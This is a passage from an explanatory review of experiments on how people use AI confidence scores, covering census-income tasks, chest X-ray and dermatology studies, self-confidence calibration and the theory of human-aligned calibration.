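Choosing between human and AI answers by confidence can fall short even when a person doesn't make the choice. Shi and colleagues had a computer choose between the raters' answer and the model's by comparing confidence, across 260 combinations of dataset, score and pairing. Even the best-performing rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate source alone. The models' stated confidence did separate their right answers from their wrong ones to some extent, with an AUC of 0.73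 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini.

The gap in AI accuracy between high-scoring and low-scoring cases can overstate how useful the score is when the person and the AI disagree. In the invented example where the same cases are hard for both, the AI is right on 88% of high-scoring cases and 62% of low-scoring ones, a difference of 26 points. Among disagreements alone, it is right on 9 of 12 high-scoring cases (75%) and 11 of 18 low-scoring ones (61%), a difference of 14 points. Much of the information in the score is about which cases are easy, and on those the person usually agrees with the AI already.

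### What a calibrated score leaves out

A calibrated score may mislead people who know something the AI does not, and they have the best chance of correcting it. Suppose an AI without access to marital status predicts that each of 100 people earns less than $50,000. It gives every prediction a score of 70%, and 70 of them are right. If 40 of the people are married and the AI is right about only 16 of them, it is right about 54 of the other 60. The score matches the AI's overall accuracy, but the AI is 40% accurate for married people and 90% accurate for the rest. Someone who can see marital status would be right more often by overriding the AI on the married people, but could not tell this from the score.

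*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that for some kinds of data, even a perfectly rational person cannot always decide optimally with calibrated scores. It proposes calibrating the scores separately for cases where the person feels sure and cases where they feel unsure, so that predictions scored at 70% are right 70% of the time in each group. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports an online card game with 703 players in which the researchers could adjust how well the AI's confidence fitted the players' own. Players benefited more from the AI's help when the fit was better, and recalibrating the scores as the 2023 paper proposes improved both the fit and the results.

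This gap between calibration and usefulness probably does not explain Zhang and colleagues' result by itself. Participants who worked with the full AI had no extra information, yet they gained no more from the score than the others did.

### The same census data with more people

One larger study did find a gain in accuracy. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) had 445 people each judge 40 cases from census data, German credit records or data on students' grades. Those who saw the AI's prediction with a display of its uncertainty were more accurate than those who saw only the prediction.

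The study differed from Zhang and colleagues' in several ways that could have produced the gain. It had nearly 150 people in each of the groups compared, enough to detect an improvement of about two points by the same rough calculation as before. Its AI was right on 88% of the census cases, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy, even if they didn't follow it selectively. The researchers also used the true answers to check the quality of the uncertainty estimates before showing them, which a developer cannot do for new cases, and they say their method is not designed for real use. The result is good evidence that showing people trustworthy uncertainty estimates can help them, but it doesn't establish whether an ordinary classifier's score would.

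### Three classifiers and a display of shades

In Tejeda Lemus and colleagues' image experiment, showing confidence did change accuracy, but in opposite directions for the weakest and the best of the three classifiers. All three were versions of the same neural network, pretrained on ordinary photographs. The weakest had no further training, the middle one trained on distorted images for a tenth of one pass through the training set, and the best trained on them for ten full passes. A separate group of 145 people provided the human baseline.

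The table shows the results for the middle classifier beside those for the other two. The odds are for participants who saw the shades of green, relative to those who saw only the top answer.

| Classifier | Odds of switching | Odds of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Well below human accuracy | 56% higher | 23% lower |
| Near human accuracy | 41% higher | No significant difference |
| Above human accuracy | 30% lower | 14% higher |

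A percentage change in the odds of being right is larger than the resulting change in accuracy, measured in percentage points. If participants would have been right 75% of the time without the shades, a 14% rise in the odds brings them to about 77%, and a 23% fall brings them to about 70%.

The middle row resembles the income experiment. When the AI was about as good as the participants, showing its confidence made them switch more but did not make them significantly more accurate. With the best classifier, participants switched less and were right more often, so the shades must have helped them resist some bad advice or choose better when they switched. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that without the shades, people followed a generally good AI even when they felt sure of their own answer, and that a pale shade gave them a reason to keep it. This selective reliance could raise *q*. It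 may be easier with images than with census profiles because people and a neural network may make mistakes on different images, but the researchers did not measure how often their errors overlapped.

The evidence for the gain is weak. It comes from 20 people who saw the shades and 21 who did not, and the confidence interval runs from 2% to 28%. The researchers describe a regression that adjusts for how distorted each image was, but they mention no adjustment for each participant having made 192 of the decisions. If some people are better at recognising blurred pictures, those decisions are not independent and the true interval is wider. The interval for the harm from the weakest classifier is further from zero, at 10% to 36%, but it has the same problem.

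Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that poor calibration explains the harm, since a dark shade on a wrong answer may have misled people. They acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of poor calibration from that of the classifier's low accuracy.

The shades also revealed the AI's other candidate answers, which further complicates the results. Seeing a second candidate could help people whose AI is usually nearly right and distract people whose AI is usually wrong, even if they ignored how dark the shades were. The switch rate in this study also counts any change of answer, including changes to the AI's second choice or to something the AI never favoured.

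Tejeda Lemus and colleagues call for experiments that vary accuracy and calibration independently. Temperature scaling is one way to do this, because it changes a classifier's scores without changing its answers. Researchers could show one group shading based on the weakest classifier's original scores and another group shading based on its recalibrated scores. If both groups did worse than people who saw no shading, poor calibration could not be the whole explanation. Adding a group that saw the same list of candidates without shading would show how much of the effect comes from the list.

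## Doctors shown an AI's probabilities

The people in the income experiment knew little that the AI did not, but doctors often have information the AI lacks. A program that reads X-rays usually has only the image, while the radiologist may also know that the patient has a fever and a cough. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested what radiologists do with an AI's probabilities, both with and without such information about the patient. The AI alone outperformed most of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not make their diagnoses more accurate on average.

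### The chest X-ray experiment

The researchers, who first circulated their results in 2023, recruited 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. About 60% had used AI tools for radiology before.

The doctors read chest X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's hospitals. For each patient, they used a slider to give the probability of various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad conditions. One is airspace opacity, a patch of lung that looks white because of fluid, pus or blood. The other is abnormality of the heart and the central part of the chest around it.

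The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It gives a separate probability for each condition, and these need not add up to 100%, since a patient can have several conditions or none. Each probability converts easily into a confidence score. A 5% chance of opacity amounts to the answer "no opacity" with 95% confidence, and a probability near 50% means the AI is unsure.

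Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, with both, and with neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. It can change how an image should be interpreted. An opacity in a patient with a cough is probably pneumonia, but cancer becomes more likely if the patient has no cough.

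In the largest group, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients once, 15 under each condition. The other 68 read the same patients both with and without the AI, so the researchers could compare each radiologist's two judgments of the same X-ray. The Vietnamese radiologists waited at least two weeks before reading a patient's case again, so that they would forget their earlier answer.

Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and looked at 50 example X-rays with its output. They also had to correctly answer questions about how it worked, including whether it used the clinical history, which it did not.

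Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai Hospital to judge every patient. A condition counted as present if the radiologists' average probability for it was above 50%, which means that "accuracy" in this experiment is agreement with their panel.

### No gain on average

The main measure is the distance between a radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which counts as 100% for "present" and 0% for "absent". A radiologist who says 70% when the panel says "present" is 30 percentage points off. The table gives the average distance under each condition, calculated from the paper's estimates.

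| What the radiologist saw | Average distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|
| X-ray only | 22.6 points |
| X-ray and AI probabilities | 22.9 points |
| X-ray and clinical history | 21.7 points |
| X-ray, history and AI probabilities | 22.1 points |

Clinical history brought the radiologists closer to the panel by a small, statistically significant amount, but the AI did not. This null result is much firmer than the one in the income experiment because the standard error on the AI's effect is only 0.4 points. An improvement of more than about half a point is unlikely.

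When the radiologists could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved about 18% closer to them. The AI's AUC, the chance that it rates a patient with the condition above one without it, was 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of the AI's probabilities and the radiologists' reached 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked.

However, the AI's lead over the radiologists depends partly on using the panel's verdict as the standard. When Agarwal and colleagues used the average opinion of the other participants instead, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The finding that the AI did not help on average depends less on the choice of standard. Across the alternatives they tried, the AI's effect ranged from a 0.6-point improvement to a 1.9-point decline.

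The experiment compares giving radiologists the AI's probabilities with giving them no AI output, so it cannot show whether they would have done better or worse with only the label "opacity" or "no opacity".

### When the AI was sure and when it was not

The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI gave a condition a probability below 20%, seeing that number brought radiologists' judgments closer to the panel's. When the probability was in the middle of the scale, seeing it moved their judgments further from the panel's, and they made more wrong decisions about follow-up. Very few patients had a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of showing high probabilities.

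The AI improved the radiologists' judgment of patients they were unsure about when working alone, but worsened their judgment of patients they had confidently cleared.

An uncertain AI prediction, such as a 45% probability, seems at worst useless, since a radiologist can ignore it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared how radiologists used such predictions with how an ideal reader would use them.

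### The ideal Bayesian reader

An ideal Bayesian reader adjusts an estimate by as much as new evidence warrants. The calculation is simplest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. A probability of 60% is odds of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence when the condition is present divided by its probability when the condition is absent.

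Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the chance of an opacity at 60%, and the AI then gives 40%. An ideal reader would consider how often the AI gives about 40% to patients whose X-rays look like this one to the radiologist, both with and without an opacity. If it does so for 10% of those with an opacity and 20% of those without, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, so the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75 and the probability falls to 43%.

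Agarwal and colleagues describe real readers with a formula that allows for mistakes:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{likelihood ratio of the AI's output}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds})$$

The ideal reader has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the likelihood ratio for patients who look the same to them. The researchers estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who had read the same patients with and without the AI. They trained a separate program on these readings to work out what an ideal reader would have concluded from the radiologist's first opinion and the AI's probability.

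### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

The best-fitting formula had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and their own evidence nearly full weight. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect.

By itself, this mistake only wastes information. If the radiologist in the example gives the AI a weight of 0.26 and makes no other error, the probability falls from 60% to 56% instead of 43%. The change is too small but in the right direction. The paper proves that readers who make only this mistake can never be worse off for seeing the AI's output, so the mistake cannot explain the harm from uncertain probabilities.

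The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, though both came from the same X-ray. The paper's term for this is signal dependence neglect. A radiologist who makes this mistake judges the AI's 40% against all patients, not just those with similar X-rays. Suppose 15% of all patients have an opacity, and the AI gives about 40% to a fifth of the patients with an opacity and a twentieth of those without. The likelihood ratio is now 4. The AI is responding to the same white patch that led the radiologist to say 60%, but its 40% seems to be strong evidence for an opacity because it is far above 15%. Counting the patch twice raises the odds of an opacity from 1.5 to 6.

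| Reader who starts at 60% and sees the AI's 40% | Final probability |
|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesian | 43% |
| Gives the AI a weight of 0.26, with no other mistake | 56% |
| Ignores the overlap, with no other mistake | 86% |
| Ignores the overlap, with the estimated weights of 0.26 and 0.88 | 67% |

The last reader becomes more confident that an opacity is present after seeing that the AI gave it a lower probability than they did. The real radiologists showed the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, they reported higher probabilities than they did without it, whereas an ideal reader would have reported lower ones.

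In 22.5% of the assessments, as here, ignoring the overlap reverses the direction in which the AI's number should move the reader. In those assessments, the AI moved radiologists 4.2 points further from the panel, while an ideal reader would have moved 8.5 points closer. Over all assessments, the paper's figures imply that the AI would have moved an ideal reader nearly 8 points closer to the panel, about a third of the average distance.

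No radiologist could be expected to achieve all of that gain. The program that stands in for the ideal reader learned from thousands of cases labeled with the panel's verdicts, and it also corrects the radiologists' miscalibration. On average, the radiologists put the chance of a condition at 23%, but the panel found one in about 15% of cases.

This miscalibration also affects the estimated weights. When Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' own opinions for it before fitting the formula, the weights were 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist, which are too close to suggest that radiologists neglect the AI in particular. The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted best, though all versions fitted worse than before. The evidence is therefore stronger for the double counting than for the low weight on the AI.

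Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from mistaken beliefs about the AI. The AI's probabilities may have misled them. In the largest group, these appear to have averaged about 31%, twice the share of cases in which the panel found a condition. A radiologist who took a 40% at face value would have estimated too high even without counting any evidence twice. The researchers did rule out the simpler explanation that fear of liability makes radiologists only revise upwards, because the radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability.

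The AI's effect varied widely among radiologists, and 48% did better with it than without it. Neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would gain. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found that radiologists with a more realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more.

### Dividing the cases between doctor and AI

If seeing the AI's probability often makes a radiologist's judgment worse, a hospital might do better to use the number to decide who should read the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues used the probability to calculate whether each case is best assigned to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who sees the AI's output. They assumed that each reading by a radiologist costs $10 and the AI costs nothing, and they varied the cost of missing a condition. From the radiologists' follow-up decisions, they estimated that a false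 alarm costs about half as much as a miss.

For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on more of the cases the AI is unsure about, up to 51% of all cases, and should read most of these without seeing its output. It would be worth consulting ideal Bayesian readers more often, and they would see the AI's probability. Even with such readers, the AI alone should decide 21% of cases when a miss costs $10,000, because the reader would always agree with it on those cases.

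The authors conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI". That conclusion depends partly on radiologists making mistakes that training might correct. It also depends on the AI's advantage over most radiologists, which is smaller when accuracy is judged against their colleagues' opinion. Radiologists might also read scans differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI. Agarwal and Moehring have since tried a similar division of work with fact-checkers, and a Swedish trial has tested AI support in mammography.

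### Dermatologists and a certainty given in words

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists, to judge whether lesions in photographs were melanomas or harmless moles. Each clinician judged the same set of about 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked without the AI in the first round and saw its diagnosis in the second. In the third, they also saw which features of the lesion the AI had detected and an indication of how certain it was.

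The clinicians saw this certainty in words rather than as a number. The display read "strong evidence" for a feature if the AI's calibrated score for it was above 0.7, and "some evidence" otherwise. Chanda and colleagues counted the AI as confident about a lesion if it had strong evidence of at least one feature.

Clinicians rated their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10. When they could see the AI's certainty, their ratings averaged 7.82 if the AI was confident and 7.69 if it was not. The difference is statistically significant (*p* = .039), but much of it may not be due to the display. In the previous round, the same clinicians saw the same images without the AI's certainty, and their ratings averaged 7.54 and 7.47. That gap is not significant on its own, but it is only 0.06 of a point smaller than the gap with the display. Chanda and colleagues report no test of whether the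 two gaps differ.

Clinicians rated their trust in the AI's diagnosis almost the same when the AI was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96). But in the income experiment, people switched to the AI's answer much more often when its score was high. A two-level phrase about a lesion's features may be harder to act on than a percentage attached to the answer. The clinicians might also have acted on the AI's certainty without reporting more trust.

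Clinicians were right 72.3% of the time with the AI's diagnosis alone and 73.2% with the features and certainty, not a significant difference. They agreed with the AI slightly more often in the last round (79.5% against 77.1%). The features and certainty always appeared together and in the last round, so the study can't separate their effects.

### A score that said nothing about the case

Dermatologists made much less use of an AI in an experiment that did show them a number. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists rated 24 lesions from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malign"). They then saw the AI's rating on the same scale, such as "83% malignant", and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate, and made it wrong on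 5 of the 24 lesions.

When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139 of 1,384 cases, a relative AI reliance of 10%. When the dermatologist's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong, the dermatologist kept the right answer in 86% of cases. The dermatologists' accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, though always following the AI would have given 79%.

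The AI's scores could not have helped the dermatologists decide when to follow it. The researchers placed each of its answers at a random point 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so the score was always between 75% and 85%, whether the answer was right or wrong. The AI was roughly calibrated, since 79% of its answers were correct, but its scores did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The dermatologists could not discover this during the task because they learned which answers were right only after the last lesion. The study therefore shows how little they followed the AI, but not how they would have treated an informative score.

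The 10% figure is also partly due to strict scoring. An answer between 41 and 60 counted as wrong, so a dermatologist who followed the advice by moving from 45 to 58 on a malignant lesion was still marked wrong. But the average weight of advice was also low. Dermatologists moved about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position, while people in advice experiments usually move about a third. More experienced dermatologists moved less.

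Doctors may become more willing to follow an AI they use every day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists while their hospitals introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year. Patient mortality did not change, so the growing agreement does not show that diagnoses improved.

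### Adding probabilities to a bare diagnosis

Clinical experiments seldom isolate the effect of showing doctors a probability. Some AI tools give only a label. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, which tested one such tool, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when the AI's suggestion was correct and in 40.0% when it was wrong. The tool's developers now plan to show its certainty beside the label, hoping clinicians will trust it more selectively.

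Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, came closer to testing that idea. They asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and then also with its probability for each of the three categories. In two further stages, they were shown where the AI had located a tumour. Each stage had ten images, and the AI was right on 81% of cases overall.

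Low scores made the clinicians trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer over the diagnosis. High scores made them trust it more, but they also relied on it too much, and their accuracy fell. As in the income experiment, trust followed the score without any gain in accuracy. The evidence is weaker here because all the clinicians went through the stages in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have produced some of the change between stages. In every stage with AI advice, they also saw the advice before giving their own diagnosis. In an earlier study, Rezaeian and colleagues had found no improvement in trust when they added confidence scores and other explanations.

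## The person's own confidence and the gap between it and the AI's

A person deciding whether to follow an AI needs to know both its confidence score and their own chance of being right without it. The doctors in the clinical experiments had to estimate that chance themselves, and people often estimate it badly. A person's estimate, or self-confidence, can also change while they work with an AI.

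### The comparison rule

The confidence gap is the AI's score minus the person's self-confidence. Under Li and Steyvers's ideal rule, a person sides with whoever is more likely to be right, and so follows the AI whenever the gap is positive.

Suppose a person and an AI answer the same yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated. The person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the AI is

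$$P(\text{AI right} \mid \text{disagree}) = \frac{a(1-h)}{a(1-h) + h(1-a)}$$

This is more than one half exactly when *a* is larger than *h*. If the person is right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, the AI is right in 62% of their disagreements. The figure is lower than 75% because the person's disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer.

The rule can make a person more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, even when the AI's score never changes. For example, an AI might give every answer a score of 75% and be right on 75% of them. Working alone, a person is right on 85% of the half of cases they find easy and 55% of the half they find hard, or 70% overall. If the person knows this, they will answer the easy cases alone, follow the AI on the hard ones, and be right 80% of the time. The table shows the results for two other people who are equally skilled and apply the same rule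 but misjudge their own accuracy.

| Person | Self-confidence on easy cases | Self-confidence on hard cases | What the rule tells them to do | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 85% | 55% | Follow the AI on hard cases only | 80% |
| Overconfident | 95% | 80% | Never follow the AI | 70% |
| Underconfident | 70% | 52% | Always follow the AI | 75% |

The AI's score is perfectly calibrated in every row, so the differences come from self-confidence alone. Self-confidence also needs to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A person who felt 70% sure of every answer would be calibrated on average, but would always follow the AI and be right 75% of the time.

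The review *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that the gap between the AI's confidence and the person's own influences whether people rely on the AI. But they may misjudge this gap, for example when they check facts with an AI's help and are overconfident in their own evidence.

### Self-confidence in the chess experiment

In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tracked both kinds of confidence while people solved chess puzzles. They found that people's self-confidence, not their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions.

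*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 100 people who knew the rules of chess each solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final move. The software told them whether the final move was advantageous. They then rated their own ability to make good chess moves, and the AI's, on a five-point scale.

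The researchers controlled the AI's quality with Stockfish, a strong chess program. A good suggestion was the best move on the board, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always left the player worse off. For half the participants, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. For the other half, these rates were reversed. Participants won 5 points for an advantageous move and lost 5 for a bad one, and they needed more than 40 points, or at least 20 good moves, to earn a prize. Accepting every suggestion would have produced about 18 good moves in one order and 12 in the other, so participants had to be selective or play well themselves to win it.

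Participants often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. Chong and colleagues describe a vicious cycle in which this self-blame leads people to keep relying on an AI that performs badly. For example, a chess player might find a good move, drop it for the AI's bad suggestion and then be told that the final move was disadvantageous. If the player concludes that they are bad at chess, they will be more inclined to accept the next suggestion, which is probably also bad.

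The feedback made this mistake easy to make. The software recorded whether each player's first move was good, but it told players only about their final move. A player who gave up a good move for a bad one never learned that the first had been better. Feedback on both moves might have stopped players from repeating the mistake, but the experiment did not test this.

The AI did not display a confidence score, so the result does not show that people would ignore one. "Confidence in the AI" here means the player's general opinion of it, which changes slowly, whereas a score can fall from 95% to 55% between one puzzle and the next. The link between self-confidence and acceptance is also a correlation, because the researchers varied the AI's quality and did not directly vary the players' self-confidence.

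Confidence in the AI did matter in a related study by the same team, Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*. Participants designed a truss, a framework of connected bars, with suggestions from an AI. Higher confidence in the AI made them more likely to accept its suggestions, while higher self-confidence made them less likely to. Their self-confidence dropped whenever the AI's accuracy changed, even if the AI had improved.

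### Correcting people's self-confidence

If people rely on AI badly because they misjudge their own accuracy, correcting their self-confidence should help. *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three studies using the same census task as the income experiment. Participants also rated their confidence in each guess from 50% to 100%.

The first study tested whether self-confidence was linked to reliance. Ninety-four people judged 20 profiles with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of them. The AI's scores were well calibrated, averaging about 60% on ten profiles, where it was right on six, and about 90% on the other ten, where it was right on nine. As in the income experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the 50 participants who saw the scores and the 44 who did not.

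Ma and colleagues measured each participant's self-calibration with the expected calibration error. Participants with a larger calibration error were more often wrong, both when the AI was right (a correlation of 0.40) and when it was wrong (0.34).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Every final answer falls into one of the two groups, so the two measures add up to the participant's overall error rate. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes but feels as sure as everyone else will have a large calibration error and many wrong final answers, even if self-confidence has no effect on how they use the AI.

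When participants disagreed with the AI, they made more mistakes if they had been sure of a wrong first answer or unsure of a right one. This is what we would expect if people keep answers they feel sure of and give up the others.

The second study compared three ways of improving self-confidence, without any AI. The 241 participants first judged ten profiles normally. They then judged 20 more in one of four conditions:

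- In the "think the opposite" group, participants named features of the profile that pointed to the other answer, and the likeliest reason they might be wrong, before giving their confidence.
- In the betting group, they staked up to ten coins on each prediction. Two hundred coins were worth a dollar, so the largest bet was five cents.
- In the feedback group, they judged 20 extra profiles before the main task. After each one they learned the right answer and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident, and at the end they saw a chart of their confidence against their accuracy.
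- The control group had no help.

All three methods made people more accurate than the control group, but only feedback and thinking the opposite improved their calibration. Thinking the opposite was more mentally demanding than the other methods. The control group had the worst calibration of the four groups, yet its members rated their self-confidence as more appropriate than the feedback and "think the opposite" groups rated theirs. Confronting their errors may have made those two groups more modest about their judgment.

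The third study combined the feedback method with an AI that showed its scores. Of 117 participants, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 went almost straight to the task. The session improved self-calibration. It did not significantly change how often people switched to the AI's answer, but when those who had the session disagreed with the AI, they more often chose whichever answer had the higher confidence, consistent with the comparison rule.

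Their final answers were also more accurate than those of the other group and those of the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. But most of this gain probably came from practice. Participants had seen the right answers for a set of profiles in the feedback session, and they were already 78% accurate in the main task before seeing any advice. Their final answers were not significantly better than their first ones, so the study does not establish complementary performance. Accuracy in disagreements with the AI, the strictest of the reliance measures, did not improve significantly either.

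Following the more confident party also had a drawback. Participants who had the feedback session made fewer mistakes than the others when the AI was sure and right or unsure and wrong, but more when it was sure and wrong or unsure and right. Even a calibrated AI must produce some cases of the second kind, because answers with a 60% score should be right only 60% of the time. Seven of the 20 profiles in the first study were of this kind. The rule should therefore help on average, but it will sometimes lead a careful person to the wrong answer.

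### Self-confidence drifting toward the AI's

The comparison rule treats the person's confidence and the AI's as two separate estimates. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing the AI's confidence changes the person's. Earlier experiments had found that people who work together become similarly confident, and that the similarity can last after they stop working together.

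The 270 participants did the census task in three stages of 40 profiles each, working alone in the first and third stages and with an AI in the second. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 profiles, and its confidence scores averaged 80.4%. Participants' own answers were 64% accurate across the three stages.

The researchers also told half the participants the correct answer after every profile. In the second stage, depending on the group, the AI advised the participant, worked as an equal partner whose answer counted if it was more confident than the participant, or made every decision while the participant watched. Participants in all three groups gave their own answer and self-confidence before seeing the AI's.

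Li and colleagues measured the drift by the distance between each participant's average self-confidence and the AI's average score. This distance shrank by about 0.42 standard deviations in the second stage. In the third stage, with the AI gone, it was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Some people whose confidence had been above the AI's became less sure, and some whose confidence had been below it became surer. The AI's role made no detectable difference, so even people who only watched it decide were affected.

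Outcome feedback weakened the drift. Participants who learned the correct answers still moved toward the AI's confidence while working with it, but in the third stage their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's than in the first. Seeing how often they were wrong probably helped them judge their own ability.

The experiment had only one AI and no group that worked without one. Most participants started out less than 80% confident, so their confidence may have risen partly because the task became familiar, although their accuracy did not rise. A second AI with scores averaging 65% would have been a better test, because familiarity could not explain people's confidence falling toward that AI's scores.

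Whether drifting toward the AI's confidence improves a person's self-calibration depends on where they start. In the second stage, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less sure than the AI, so moving toward the AI's 80% took them further from their real accuracy. Another 25 were overconfident and surer than the AI, so the drift helped them. The remaining 44 were underconfident and less sure than the AI, and the drift helped them as long as their confidence didn't rise past their accuracy.

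The drift could also make people apply the comparison rule wrongly. Under the rule, a participant who is right 64% of the time but feels 72% sure would correctly follow the AI when it disagrees with a score of 75%. If their self-confidence rose to 76%, they would keep their own answer, although the AI would be right in 63% of such disagreements if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs.

In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). The correlation fell to 0.06 and then 0.03 in the later stages, and neither value was distinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the drift disrupted the link, but the link was weak to begin with, and a change this small could be due to chance.

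They also found that people with worse self-calibration ended up with less accurate decisions. Among the 90 participants whom the AI advised, the correlation with final accuracy was −0.22, but differences in skill could explain this, as in the first study by Ma and colleagues. The evidence is stronger in the partner group, where a computer applied the comparison rule by always taking the more confident answer, and the correlation was −0.43. When people's self-calibration was worse, the computer also took the wrong answer more often, both when the person was right and when the AI was. Less skill alone would not produce that pattern, because less skilled people have fewer right answers for the computer to reject.

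When participants had the AI as an adviser, their confidence in the final decision was on average 3.0 points from the AI's mean score, compared with 7.9 points for their first answers. They switched to the AI's answer in at least 62% of disagreements, versus 27% among the people Ma and colleagues trained. This may be partly because the trained group was much better at the task.

### When calibrated scores do not fit the person

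The problems described so far come from people misjudging themselves. But Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that calibrated scores can fail even a rational person, because the scores must also be aligned with the person's own confidence.

Their argument starts from how a rational person would use two confidences. Both now refer to the same answer, such as "this patient has the disease". The doctor has a confidence *h* before seeing the AI, which gives a probability *b*. If the doctor diagnoses the disease at one pair of values, they should also diagnose it when *h* or *b* is higher and nothing else has changed. The paper calls such a strategy monotone.

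Monotone strategies can fail, as an invented example with 200 patients shows. The AI sees only a scan, while the doctor also knows the patient's history.

| Doctor's suspicion | AI's probability | Patients | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| High | 40% | 40 | 28 (70%) |
| Low | 60% | 40 | 33 (82.5%) |
| High | 60% | 60 | 27 (45%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Of the 100 patients it gives a 40% chance of having the disease, 40 have it, and of the 100 it gives a 60% chance, 60 do. The doctor's suspicion is also a fair guide, since 55% of the patients who worry the doctor have the disease, against 45% of the others. But among the patients who worry the doctor, those the AI puts at 60% are less likely to have the disease than those it puts at 40%.

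This could happen if a conspicuous but often harmless shadow on the scan raises both the doctor's suspicion and the AI's probability. When only the doctor is worried, the worry would come from the patient's history, which is better evidence than the shadow. When only the AI's probability is high, the AI would have detected a subtle pattern that the doctor missed.

The best possible strategy is to diagnose the disease in the two middle rows and rule it out in the others, which is right for 142 patients, or 71%. But a doctor who follows it would diagnose the disease when worried and shown an AI probability of 40%, and rule it out when equally worried and shown 60%. A rational doctor would have no reason to try that. The best monotone strategy is to diagnose the disease unless the doctor's suspicion is low and the AI gives 40%, which is right for 136 patients, or 68%.

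The comparison rule does even worse. When the doctor is worried and the AI gives 40%, the doctor is 55% sure that the patient has the disease and the AI is 60% sure that the patient doesn't, so the rule follows the AI and is wrong about 28 of 40 patients. It also follows the AI when the doctor is not worried and the AI gives 60%. Overall it is right for 120 patients, or 60%, the same number as the AI alone. The rule fails because it assumes that the doctor's mistakes and the AI's are unrelated.

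Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations like this one. The condition that rules them out is called alignment. In plain words, if neither the person nor the AI becomes less confident that the answer is yes, the true chance of yes must not fall. In symbols, with *Y* = 1 meaning that the answer is yes,

$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

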